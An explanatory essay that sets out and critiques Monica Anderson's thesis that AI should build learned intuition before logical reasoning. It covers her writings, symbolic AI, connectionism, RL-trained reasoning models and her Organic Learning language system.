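# Monica Anderson's "Artificial Intuition" thesis: intuition before reasoning in AI

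## Monica Anderson, her essays and the AI she argued against

Monica Anderson is an independent AI researcher in Silicon Valley. She holds that intelligence rests mainly on intuition, by which she means fast, subconscious prediction and problem solving from accumulated experience. In her view, reasoning (explicit, step-by-step inference) depends on intuition. Since 2007 she has argued that AI developers should therefore start with machines that learn patterns from experience and leave logic for later.

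Anderson argued against symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them by logic. She had earned her living working in symbolic AI herself.

### From expert systems to her own research

Anderson comes from Sweden and has a master's degree in computer science from Linköping University. On Stack Overflow, she describes more than twenty years of "industrial strength traditional AI". She wrote three expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, for Cisco before leaving in 1994. She later worked on language processing at Google, until 2006, and at smaller firms including Kanisa and Kosmix. From 2013 she was chief technology officer of Sensai, a company she co-founded to analyse large collections of text.

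Anderson did her own research alongside these jobs. In *Monica Anderson Biography*, an undated page from 2024 or later, she says she began it on 1 January 2001 and funded it entirely herself from earnings and Google stock options, though she also mentions recently losing a patron of more than five years. The IT History Society's directory of computing companies dates her company, Syntience, to 13 April 2004. Syntience set out to build a program that would learn any human language from plain text, without labelled examples. It planned to license the program to other firms and keep the algorithm secret.

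Anderson has no academic publications. She writes that she has not been in academia since college and could not post even to a preprint server unless two published authors vouched for her. So almost everything on record about her thesis comes from her own websites, profiles and talks, or from bloggers who quoted them, and several of those pages are undated. These sources are good evidence of what she thought but much weaker evidence of how well her system worked, since the algorithm is a trade secret and no referee reviewed the results.

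### Symbolic AI and its brittle rules

Anderson's programs for Cisco verified product configurations, which means checking that the parts of an order fit together. A toy version shows how symbolic AI works. Suppose the machine has two facts about an order: it contains four cards that draw 150 watts each, and its power supply delivers 500 watts. A programmer has also written two rules:

- If an order contains *n* cards that draw *w* watts each, it needs *n* × *w* watts.
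- If an order needs more watts than its supply delivers, reject it.

The machine applies the first rule and gets 600 watts, then applies the second and rejects the order. It can also print the steps that led to the rejection, which is an advantage if a customer complains.

Logic of this kind was central to AI from early on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists first-order logic, the formal logic of "all" and "some", among the core techniques that AI took from philosophy. *Logic versus Statistics*, a post on the personal blog fouryears.eu, describes how much hope people once placed in "intelligent" algorithms built on formal logic and proofs.

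The toy program fails when it meets a case its rules don't cover. Suppose Cisco brings out a card that draws 150 watts for a second at start-up and 40 watts afterwards. The program rejects a valid order and cannot detect that the case is unusual. Someone has to add an exception and check that it does not interfere with the other rules. The best-known configuration program, XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation, grew in this way from several hundred rules to more than ten thousand, and a permanent team kept revising them as the products changed.

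Language has no equivalent of the data sheets that come with router parts. A programmer might write a rule that "bank" means the edge of a river whenever "river" appears nearby, and the rule will work until somebody types "the bank by the river refused my loan". Adding a rule about loans fixes that sentence but breaks others. People call hand-written rules brittle because they work perfectly in the cases the programmer foresaw but can fail completely in cases that are only slightly different.

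Before anyone wrote a rule for the toy program, an engineer had already decided that watts matter and the colour of the casing does not. Anderson later named this step epistemic reduction, which means discarding what is irrelevant in a messy situation until a usable model remains. By a model, she means a simplified description of a problem, such as an equation or a set of rules. In symbolic AI, a human does the reduction and gives the machine the result. Much of her disagreement with the field is about this division of labour.

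A different complaint concerns search. SciVortex (2012) introduced Anderson's work by contrasting it with systems that try every possible solution, and said the biggest problem with those systems was the computing resources they needed. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, lines of play, and looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion. Still, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching very fast and skipping lines that could not matter. The objection is stronger against search as an account of how people think, a point SciVortex also makes, than against search as a tool.

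### Connectionism around 2007

Connectionism is the approach that explains or builds intelligence from networks of simple connected units that learn from examples. Each unit receives numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from other units and multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came along. It adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

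Nobody writes rules about rivers or loans for the network. In the most common form of training, a procedure feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times. What the network learns is spread across all its weights, and nobody can read it as a list of rules. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, compares this to human intuition, which also develops through thousands of hours of direct experience. His comparison is close to Anderson's starting point, although her own program is not a conventional neural network.

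Neural networks were an old idea by 2007. The US Navy had shown reporters a learning machine of this type in July 1958. Interest faded around 1970, came back in the 1980s with better training methods, and faded again in the 1990s. In 2007 neural networks were used to read handwriting on cheques and do other useful jobs, but most machine learning researchers preferred statistical methods that were easier to train and analyse. A few groups were training deeper networks, with many layers of units, and getting promising results. Deep learning became widely known only in 2012, when a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin.

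When Anderson put up her website, only a minority bet on learned, subconscious-style processing as the road to general intelligence. But hand-written rules, part of what she argued against, were already in decline. *The Temporality of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the blog Quam Proxime, describes how many language researchers in the 2000s gave up on hand-built grammar trees and used massive processing power to find repeated patterns in millions of sentences. Google opened a translation service based on this statistical approach in 2006, the year Anderson left.

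Her complaint still partly applied to the statistical programs. Their designers chose what to count, usually short runs of neighbouring words, and so built in a crude model of language. Anderson wanted the machine to learn what to count.

### The writings

Anderson's earliest writing on the subject is the Artificial Intuition website, which she dates to 2007. Some of its wording survives because Rob Bryanton copied four paragraphs into *Logic vs. Intuition* (2009), a post on his blog Imagining the Tenth Dimension. In them Anderson calls intuition and logic two strategies for prediction and problem solving. She writes that people use mainly intuition for most of what they do each day, but "Logic is not better, just different." Some problems need both strategies, some are so simple that either will do, and for others the wrong choice can prevent a solution. She adds that computer-based intuition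 is "quite straightforward to implement" on a machine with a lot of memory, which had only recently become cheap. That looks optimistic, because in the biography, some fifteen years after Bryanton's post, she was still "very close" to getting her system to generate language.

She also published an essay, "Reduction Considered Harmful", in the transhumanist *h+ Magazine*. Its title follows a formula programmers know from Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 attack on the "go to" statement. Searches by title turn up no copy of the essay, and the harm she had in mind is not clear from the title alone.

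The Stack Overflow profile, from 2013 or later, is only a few paragraphs long, but it has the clearest short statement of the claim that reasoning needs something underneath it. It also links her view to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a popular account of the theory that people have two ways of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate.

Anderson presented many of her ideas in talks. She counts about a dozen videos and more than a hundred meetings of a Silicon Valley AI group, which she ran twice a month for five years. At most meetings she led an hour of what she called "AI Improv", in which she and the audience worked towards conclusions about AI together. Her Vimeo channel also carried talks by other speakers, including one by Bob Hearn on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world-class player in 2016. The blog Zenpundit embedded that video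 in a post about her work.

In June 2017 she began a numbered series of essays. Ghost's *Experimental Epistemology* listing dates "Why AI Works" to 12 June, "Our Greatest Invention" to 23 June and "Two Dirty Words" to 26 June. The texts of all three are unavailable, and the titles alone are not enough to establish what she argued.

Anderson marks "The Red Pill of Machine Learning" as her most important writing. An excerpt appears in *Experimental Epistemology*, an undated introduction on her Substack newsletter. Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, and philosophers already used "experimental epistemology" for studies of how people judge what counts as knowledge. Anderson uses the term to mean writing a theory of learning or understanding in enough detail to program it, running the program, and seeing how well the theory does. In the excerpt, she also offers several sayings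 as hints for designers, including "You cannot Reason about that which you do not Understand."

"The Red Pill" adds the thesis that machine learning is not scientific. Anderson means that a scientist has to choose a model before any equation is of use, that the choice draws on experience, and that science has no equations for making it. She says AI research should concentrate on getting machines to make that choice themselves. Taken literally, her thesis is too strong, because researchers do have equations about learning, such as the scaling laws that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of its training data. But she has a point in a narrower sense, because none of those equations identifies what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

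The newest writings are posts on the same Substack, *Zeroth Principles of AI*. Its name refers to a level "below" the first principles of science, where Anderson places epistemology. Anderson published "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness" there on 15 August 2024, with the subtitle "Intelligence is fortunately not Scientific". (NP-hard problems are ones that nobody knows a fast way to always solve exactly.) Eleven more posts followed between January and 5 May 2025. They include "AI Ethics", in which Anderson advises starting from epistemology, and "Beyond Science", subtitled "Holism Will Dominate The 21st Century". "LLMs Are Not" is about how people describe large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie current chatbots.

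### From intuition and logic to holism and reductionism

Bryanton called Anderson's approach "holistic" in his own commentary, but the word "holism" does not appear in the paragraphs he copied in 2009. At that point Anderson contrasted intuition with logic, both mental activities, and treated them as suited to different tasks.

In the Stack Overflow profile, Anderson instead uses the terms understanding and reasoning. By understanding she means the basic learned skill of recognising what matters in a situation, and she writes that reasoning "requires Understanding as a base". This is a stronger claim than the one in the copied paragraphs, which describe two tools that need not depend on each other. She may well have believed it already in 2007, but four paragraphs are not enough to tell.

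During her years at Sensai she also spoke of "model-free methods", and here the subject moves from minds to engineering. A method is model-free in her sense when programmers supply no model of the problem domain and the system learns its own. The system may end up full of models, so the term describes what the programmer leaves out. (In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, "model-free" has another meaning: the program learns what to do without learning to predict how its surroundings will respond.)

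Anderson had widened the contrast again by July 2023, when she appeared on The Futurists podcast episode *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023). She argued that science relies on a reductionist approach instead of holistic principles, and that all problem-solving methods fall into two categories. Given what she means by reduction, a reductionist first reduces a situation to a model and then works on the model, while a holist relies on accumulated experience without ever writing the model down.

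Her practical advice hardly changed over this time. She held that engineers should let the machine learn what matters instead of giving it rules. But her claim broadened from how people get through the day, to how engineers should build AI, to what science can and cannot do. The broader versions are harder to check. Psychologists can test how much of an everyday skill runs without conscious steps, while whether machine learning is "scientific" depends a good deal on how one defines science.

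The title of the *h+* essay describes reduction as harmful, but the Syntience description on the IT History Society's site describes it as the biggest problem in AI and presents deep learning's success at it as good news. These views seem opposed, but they are compatible if the harm comes from programmers doing the reduction in advance. That reading would fit "model-free methods", but it remains a guess without the text of the essay.

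She also renamed her own program. In 2009 it was "Artificial Intuition". The Syntience description, written after 2012, presents it as a "West Pole" deep neural network and on that basis calls Anderson a pioneer of the field. The term comes from an old joke in cognitive science that puts the rule-based school at an East Pole in Massachusetts and its rivals out towards the Pacific. The biography describes her work since 2001 as "23 years of experience of LLM research". This uses the term loosely, since she was then still adapting the word-by-word prediction of GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, to her system and had no results to publish from it.

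## The argument that intuition comes before reasoning

Anderson's case for intuition-first AI runs together four claims:

- People use intuition for most of what they do each day.
- Reasoning depends on understanding that is already there.
- The brain is not built on logic.
- AI developers should therefore start with intuition and build upwards.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Most of what survives in Anderson's own words is brief, and the fullest account of how she connected the claims is in *Epistemic Reduction and Admissible Projection*, an undated monograph by Flyxion, a pseudonymous independent researcher. Flyxion quotes a line from each of her three June 2017 essays, including "Intelligence = Understanding + Reasoning" from "Why AI Works". The monograph then tries to prove her ideas as theorems in Flyxion's own geometric theory. Those theorems are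 not Anderson's, so the monograph is useful here mainly as a record of her views.

### Everyday intuition

A longer, unsigned version of the paragraphs on Imagining the Tenth Dimension appears on a class blog as *Intuitive vs Logical* (2014) and adds the examples of daily actions that they lack. It opens with Anderson's wording, so the rest is probably hers too. The examples include predicting limb positions, controlling muscles, speaking, reading and driving a car, all of which people do "without thinking". The text assigns mathematics, physics and chemistry to logic, since explicit models make accurate prediction possible in those fields.

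Psychologists broadly agree that experience greatly influences thought outside awareness. *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought* (2021), a review, identifies three ways this happens: automaticity, reward-based association and spreading activation (one idea bringing related ideas to mind). The review covers reasoning and creativity as well as snap judgements, and it supports Anderson's argument by suggesting that even deliberate thought draws on unconscious processes.

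But frequent use doesn't show that intuition is enough. A person may take eight thousand steps in a day and do one calculation about a mortgage, and the calculation may matter more. Intuition can also be wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer at once that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, because *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, where *x* is the ball's price in dollars. In the early text, Anderson allows for this by warning about choosing the wrong strategy.

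Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a skilled person's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn it. A commenter on the class-blog post repeated a herbal teacher's warning about people who chose herbs by intuition alone and ate poisonous plants.

Anderson links her view to Kahneman's theory of fast and slow thinking. According to Flyxion, though, Kahneman treats the two systems as interacting parts of one mind, while Anderson thinks they need fundamentally different kinds of computation. On her account, mistakes in understanding tend to be near misses, while reasoning is reliable inside its model but can fail badly outside it.

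Critics doubt that thinking divides neatly into fast and slow. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features attributed to fast thinking (unconscious, unintentional, effortless, uncontrollable) don't reliably occur together. An experienced driver, for instance, steers intentionally but with little effort. In *Fast Logic?* (2017), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer reasoning problems against a deadline while remembering a pattern, then answer again with time to think. People whose final answer was right had often given it the first time. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already defended a narrower theory in 2013, in which the main difference between the two kinds of thinking is whether they need working memory. That theory is compatible with Anderson's thesis, but it gives her less reason to think that intuition and logic need separate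 machinery.

### What a rule-writer has to specify

Any adult knows that "it" refers to the vase in both "Anna dropped the bowling ball on the vase and it broke" and "Anna dropped the vase on the bowling ball and it broke." They usually don't notice that there was anything to work out.

A programmer might start with the rule that "it" means the nearest noun, which works for the first sentence but fails for the second. A rule that "it" means the thing Anna dropped works for the second but fails for the first. So the programmer lists fragile objects and adds a rule that when something hard hits something fragile, the fragile thing breaks. But that rule doesn't explain why Anna's phone breaks when she drops it in the bath, where nothing hard is involved. If she drops the phone on the vase, both are fragile, and the program needs a way to keep both readings until a later sentence shows which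 is right.

A learner gets there differently. It reads a lot of text and picks up which words occur in which surroundings. Among the design hints in *Experimental Epistemology* is the saying "You are known by the company you keep", which Anderson gives as the justification for embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words. In effect the learner compares two conditional probabilities:

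*P*(the vase broke | the words so far) and *P*(the ball broke | the words so far)

It chooses the larger without anyone having to define "fragile". The link between vases and breaking, or between baths and ruined phones, would be what Anderson calls a micro-intuition, one of the many small learned associations from which she thinks intelligence emerges.

Association can also fail. If Anna drops a rubber vase on a glass ball and something breaks, a crude learner that has seen thousands of broken vases may still conclude that it was the vase. The programmer's rule about fragile materials correctly picks the ball. Large language models handle such sentences because they learn from much more context than pairs of neighbouring words.

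Now suppose the shop has a rule that whoever breaks an item pays for it. It takes one logical step to conclude that Anna owes the price of the vase, but that step depends on first knowing what broke, and the rule doesn't help determine that.

### Whether reasoning needs understanding

Cases like this motivate Anderson's maxim that nobody can reason about what they do not understand. Taken literally, the maxim is false, because anyone can conclude from "all blickets are wugs" and "Tom is a blicket" that Tom is a wug without knowing what a blicket is. A program that checks router orders can likewise reject an order without understanding electricity.

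Anderson could reply that such a program isn't reasoning *about* routers, because only the engineer connects its symbols with real hardware. That seems fair, but it leaves the weaker claim that useful reasoning needs understanding somewhere, though not necessarily in the machine that does the reasoning.

Flyxion attributes a stronger thesis to her, that reasoning presupposes understanding but not the reverse. *Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, both supports and complicates this. It describes how people acquire a skill in stages. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an expert changes gear by feel and may be unable to state a rule. The brothers also had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers, read out at about one a second, while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly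 weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, so his play evidently needed little conscious calculation, at least at that speed.

The Dreyfus novice, however, learns rules first and gains intuition afterwards, the reverse of Anderson's order. Anderson can answer that the novice must already be able to see the speedometer and understand the instructor, and that nobody learned those skills from a rulebook. Her thesis therefore holds best for basic perception and language. For more advanced skills, intuition and reasoning depend on each other, because deliberate practice can turn explicit rules into intuition.

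Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), found empirical weaknesses in both the stage theory and the rival theory of Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI. Simon took intuition seriously without giving up symbols, explaining expert intuition as the recognition of stored patterns.

### Choosing what to leave out

Epistemic reduction is Anderson's best argument for putting understanding first. Physics offers a simple case. A student drops a steel ball from a height *h* of 20 metres and wants to know how long it will fall. With *g* = 9.8 metres per second squared:

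*h* = ½*gt*², so *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) ≈ 2.0 seconds

The equation's answer is good for a steel ball but badly wrong for a feather. Algebra cannot reveal the problem because the equation has no term for air, which somebody decided did not matter before the algebra started.

That decision requires knowledge of the whole situation. As Flyxion explains Anderson's view, nobody can tell whether a feature matters by examining it alone. Air, for example, matters for some objects and purposes but not others. Models are so powerful because once a scientist has made the choice, other people can use the equation without the scientist's experience. Anderson calls model-based problem solving "the greatest invention our species has ever made" in "Our Greatest Invention", which Flyxion quotes. But models are also easy to misuse, because people can learn the equation without learning when it stops working.

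A machine could choose its model by explicit reasoning, for example by testing several equations against measurements and keeping the one with the smallest error. But someone has to supply the candidate equations and decide how to score them, and those are further modelling choices. This sequence of choices has to stop at something that nobody reached by reasoning. Anderson is right up to this point, but the argument does not establish that the stopping point must be *learned intuition*. It could be an evolved instinct, a designer's arbitrary decision or blind trial and error.

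Flyxion goes further and says that a system with a hand-made model cannot discover that a discarded feature matters. This is true of a program that only manipulates its model, but people can compare a model with observations and reason about what it left out. In the 1840s, Uranus kept departing from its calculated orbit, and Urbain Le Verrier used the discrepancies to work out where an unknown planet, missing from the model, should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position.

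### "Bizarre" domains

In 2007 Anderson also tried to say where logical models fail. Flyxion reports that she called such areas "bizarre domains", a term she took from Stephen Kercel, and gave four criteria:

- **Chaos:** small differences at the start grow into large ones.
- **Holism:** what a part does depends on the whole context.
- **Ambiguity:** more than one interpretation is valid.
- **Emergence:** the system has properties that disappear when someone takes it apart.

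A bizarre domain has at least one instance of each. Everyday conversation is a plausible example, but chess isn't one, because the board position is never ambiguous and programs that relied on search played it very well.

But not all of the criteria favour learning over logic. For example, the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ) generates a chaotic sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps the two sequences are unrelated. The model is exact and one line long, but prediction still fails because nobody can measure the starting value precisely enough. A program that learns from past sequences has the same limit.

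Ambiguity is a better criterion, but Flyxion overstates it by saying logic-based systems cannot represent several interpretations at once. Programmers can write explicit models that keep all the readings of a sentence and attach a probability to each. The criteria are more convincing as a guide to where hand-written models become impractical than as a proof that such models must fail.

### What follows from how the brain works

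The claim about the brain has the least support of the four in the surviving texts. Bryanton writes in a summary on Imagining the Tenth Dimension that AI gets into trouble because it is based on a misunderstanding of how the human mind works. In this account, logic suits problems under controlled conditions, while intuition can handle the sometimes contradictory input of everyday life. This is reasonable as a description of people.

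It has few consequences for design, however, because a network that is not organised as logic can still carry out logic. For example, a simple unit can receive two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switch on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ reaches a threshold. With both weights at 1, the unit computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if it is 1. A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 computes "not". Enough of these units together can evaluate any formula of propositional logic. Conversely, neural networks run on computer chips, which consist of logic gates.

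The founders of symbolic AI had anticipated this objection. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". In a 1988 essay, reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal Informatica, the Dreyfus brothers explain that Newell and Simon accepted that brains and computers differ totally in structure, but hypothesized that both fit the same description at a more abstract level. Facts about neurons alone therefore can't refute the hypothesis.

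In 1958 Newell and Simon announced that programmers could make any large, fast computer exhibit intuition. They expected to do this with symbols, the opposite of Anderson's approach. The Dreyfus essay traces their programme back to Leibniz, who wanted to break every concept down into its simplest elements. Anderson's point about reduction answers Leibniz better than any argument about the brain, because someone still has to decide which elements matter.

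### Learning without models

Anderson's practical proposal is to use model-free methods. The philosopher Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the broader idea that machine learning is free of theory. Andrews cites "Anderson, 2008" as an advocate of that idea, but this is Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, not Monica Anderson. He argued in "The End of Theory" that enough data makes theory unnecessary.

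Anderson's argument starts from the philosophical problem of induction. Observations alone never justify a conclusion about unseen cases, so every learner needs some prior assumption. The no free lunch theorems in mathematics make a related point. Suppose a learner has seen some labelled examples and must guess "yes" or "no" for three new ones. The three labels can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 right on average, whatever the earlier examples were. A learner can do better only if the world has some regularity and the learner's assumptions suit it.

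Andrews finds that theory enters when people formulate the problem, collect and select the data, design the model, train it and evaluate it. The main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded with a good deal of biology built in. Along with strings of amino acids, its designers gave it alignments with evolutionarily related proteins, because parts of a protein that change together may touch in the folded shape. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins as templates.

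This is decisive against Chris Anderson but only partly against Monica Anderson. Her term "model-free" excludes models of the particular domain, which leaves room for general assumptions about learning. She even concedes much of what Andrews argues by including, among her design hints in *Experimental Epistemology*, a remark by the AI researcher Patrick Winston: "You can only learn that which you already almost know".

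Andrews's point about data is harder for Anderson to avoid. A system that learns language from unlabelled text avoids the theory built into labels, but the people who wrote the text had already decided what was worth mentioning. The word "vase" is the product of an earlier reduction. So the learner does not start from the messy world, and "learning without hand-written rules" would be a more accurate name for the method.

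In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives an account of understanding that is closer to Anderson's hopes. Freeborn argues that a system understands something when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the thing modeled, and supports reliable prediction. Deep learning systems often meet this standard. Anderson would call their understanding "model-free" because no programmer supplied the model, so much of the disagreement is about terminology.

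Freeborn, however, describes this understanding as "fractured" because it is not explicitly reductive and does little to unify what the system knows. If that is right, a machine can predict very well without producing the clean scientific model that Anderson wants it to find.

### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes something close to a test of Anderson's proposal to build intuition before reasoning. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with a pretrained large language model and used reinforcement learning to produce a version called R1-Zero, without first training the model to imitate worked solutions.

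For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward *r*ᵢ, mainly for whether the final result was right, and the training procedure compared the rewards within the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of steps, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on single attempts. The full R1, which also learned from some written examples, reached 79.8%.

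This supports building AI starting with intuition, since a learned predictor came first and explicit reasoning followed. But the predictor was trained on huge amounts of human reasoning, and a rule-based program marked its answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate text from R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same competition, against 47.0% when researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model. The smaller models learned patterns from written reasoning, which counts against the idea that reasoning depends on intuition but never the reverse.

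Researchers disagree about how much ability such training adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under this measure, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the model choose good solutions more reliably from among those it could already produce.

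Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that a base model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the steps to be correct, the trained models kept an advantage. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never did, however many attempts the base model had. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to shorter training runs. Both sides start from a pretrained model, so the reasoning depends on earlier learning whichever side is right. Anderson's case is stronger if Yue and colleagues are right, because most of the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

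### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a learned system and formal logic together settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that whenever ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, the real part of *s* is ½. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

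The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

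The division of labour fits part of Anderson's thesis. Lean's checker works without any understanding of prime numbers, and it could not have chosen a promising route through the problem. That choice depended on Claude's learned skill and Alpöge's experience. People also had to make sure that the formal statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, which required judging what the symbols mean. So the proof supports the view that finding a good line of reasoning depends on prior understanding.

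It also shows why intuition is not enough. A plausible argument of that length could contain an error anywhere, and the assurance that this one has no errors comes from a program without intuition.

The proof fits poorly with Anderson's proposal to build intuition before reasoning, though it doesn't show how brains work. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean, the logical half of the partnership, in 2013, ten years before Anthropic released the first Claude. Nobody had to rebuild Lean from intuition before a learned system could use it.

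## Anderson's language-learning system and how it differs from neural networks

Anderson tried to follow her own proposal with a language-learning program that Syntience set out to build, later called Organic Learning. In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast (*Transcript of Currents 086*), she says that two of its 23 versions work, numbers 21 and 23.

### From characters to a list of units

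Organic Learning starts out empty. It takes in text as characters and adds units and links as needed. A conventional network usually has all its units and connections from the start, and training changes only their strengths. Syntience describes Organic Learning's units as discrete Java "Node" objects. Anderson calls them pseudo-neurons and the links between them pseudo-synapses. On an undated Intel DevMesh project page, *Organic Learning*, she lists matrix multiplication among the things her program does without and describes the rest as "neurons signaling neurons, as in brains".

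A second program, Understanding Machine One (UM1), reads new text after learning is complete. For each message, it returns the identifying numbers of the pseudo-neurons it reached while reading. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so close numbers don't indicate similar pseudo-neurons. Other software can sort messages by comparing their lists of numbers. Anderson wants to use UM1 in Bubble City, a proposed messaging service in which people describe a topic and receive only the messages that match it.

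Anderson publishes only an outline of this design. According to the IT History Society, Syntience planned to license the secret algorithm in a form that customers could not reverse engineer. Her Python code on GitHub is for testing the UM1 server. Outsiders can use it to check the server's answers, but they can't build their own copy or watch the program learn.

Anderson's patents don't explain how Organic Learning works. Patent Leaderboard's *Monica Anderson* credits her with 28 patents, of which 26 belong to Google, and the eight from 2017 to 2019 all concern chat or messaging. An earlier patent, *Chat system without topic-specific rooms* (Anderson, 2011), describes a system that sends each message to the users whose filters it matches. She told the podcast's host that the idea is essentially a search engine in reverse, in which the system stores the queries and checks each new document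 against them. This was a precursor to Bubble City, not Organic Learning. A patent on the learning algorithm would have required her to publish how it works.

### Jaccard distance

To decide whether two texts are alike, Anderson uses the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

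In a made-up example, one message reaches units {1, 2, 3, 4} and another reaches {2, 3, 4, 5}. They share three of the five units reached, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

A large language model instead represents text as an embedding, a vector that often has thousands of numbers, each of which can vary by degree. Anderson contrasts her measure with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, though engineers more often compare the angle between them. The vectors for "car" and "automobile" can be close together even though the words share few letters. With sets of units, the two words are similar only if the system has already learned to map them to some of the same units.

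On the other hand, sets are easier to inspect. If Bubble City wrongly files an advert under "carpooling", a programmer can look up which shared units caused the match. The IT History Society describes "semi-reified concepts" as an aid to debugging, which suggests that some units stand for recognisable things.

Sets also ignore order. If the units stood for single words, the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be zero. Units for longer sequences, such as "dog bit", would separate them, so the measured distance depends on which units the program creates.

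### Selection instead of gradients

Large language models learn by gradient descent. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that helps. Backpropagation is the method that finds all these slopes in a single pass backwards through the network. For one weight *w*, error *E* and step size *η*, the update is:

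*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

A unit that multiplies its input by *w* = 0.5 turns an input of 2 into an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. A step size of 0.05 raises *w* to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 1.44.

Anderson's alternative is variation and selection, which she takes from neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of Neural Darwinism. Edelman (1993) explains in *Neural Darwinism* that the developing brain produces many groups of neurons with different wiring, and experience then strengthens the connections in groups that respond usefully. Edelman had won a Nobel Prize for work on the immune system, which makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance and multiplies those that fit an invader.

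A selective learner could try *w* = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in the toy example and keep 0.8, which gives the best answer. It doesn't need a slope, so it can also make choices that have none, such as whether to add a unit. But it learns much less from each trial, which is a large part of why gradient descent became the dominant method. Testing a million weights one at a time takes a million runs of the network, while backpropagation gets all million slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs.

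Edelman's theory is also disputed as biology. Fernando and colleagues (2012) examined whether it is Darwinian, since evolution needs units that copy themselves and pass on their variations, while the groups of neurons in Edelman's account only grow stronger or weaker. *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism*, a page of notes on the subject, states that vertebrate immune systems are known to work by selection, but that this is only a hypothesis for the wiring of individual brains. Selection can still work in software, where genetic algorithms have used it for decades, but these doubts weaken the argument that a program should use selection because brains do.

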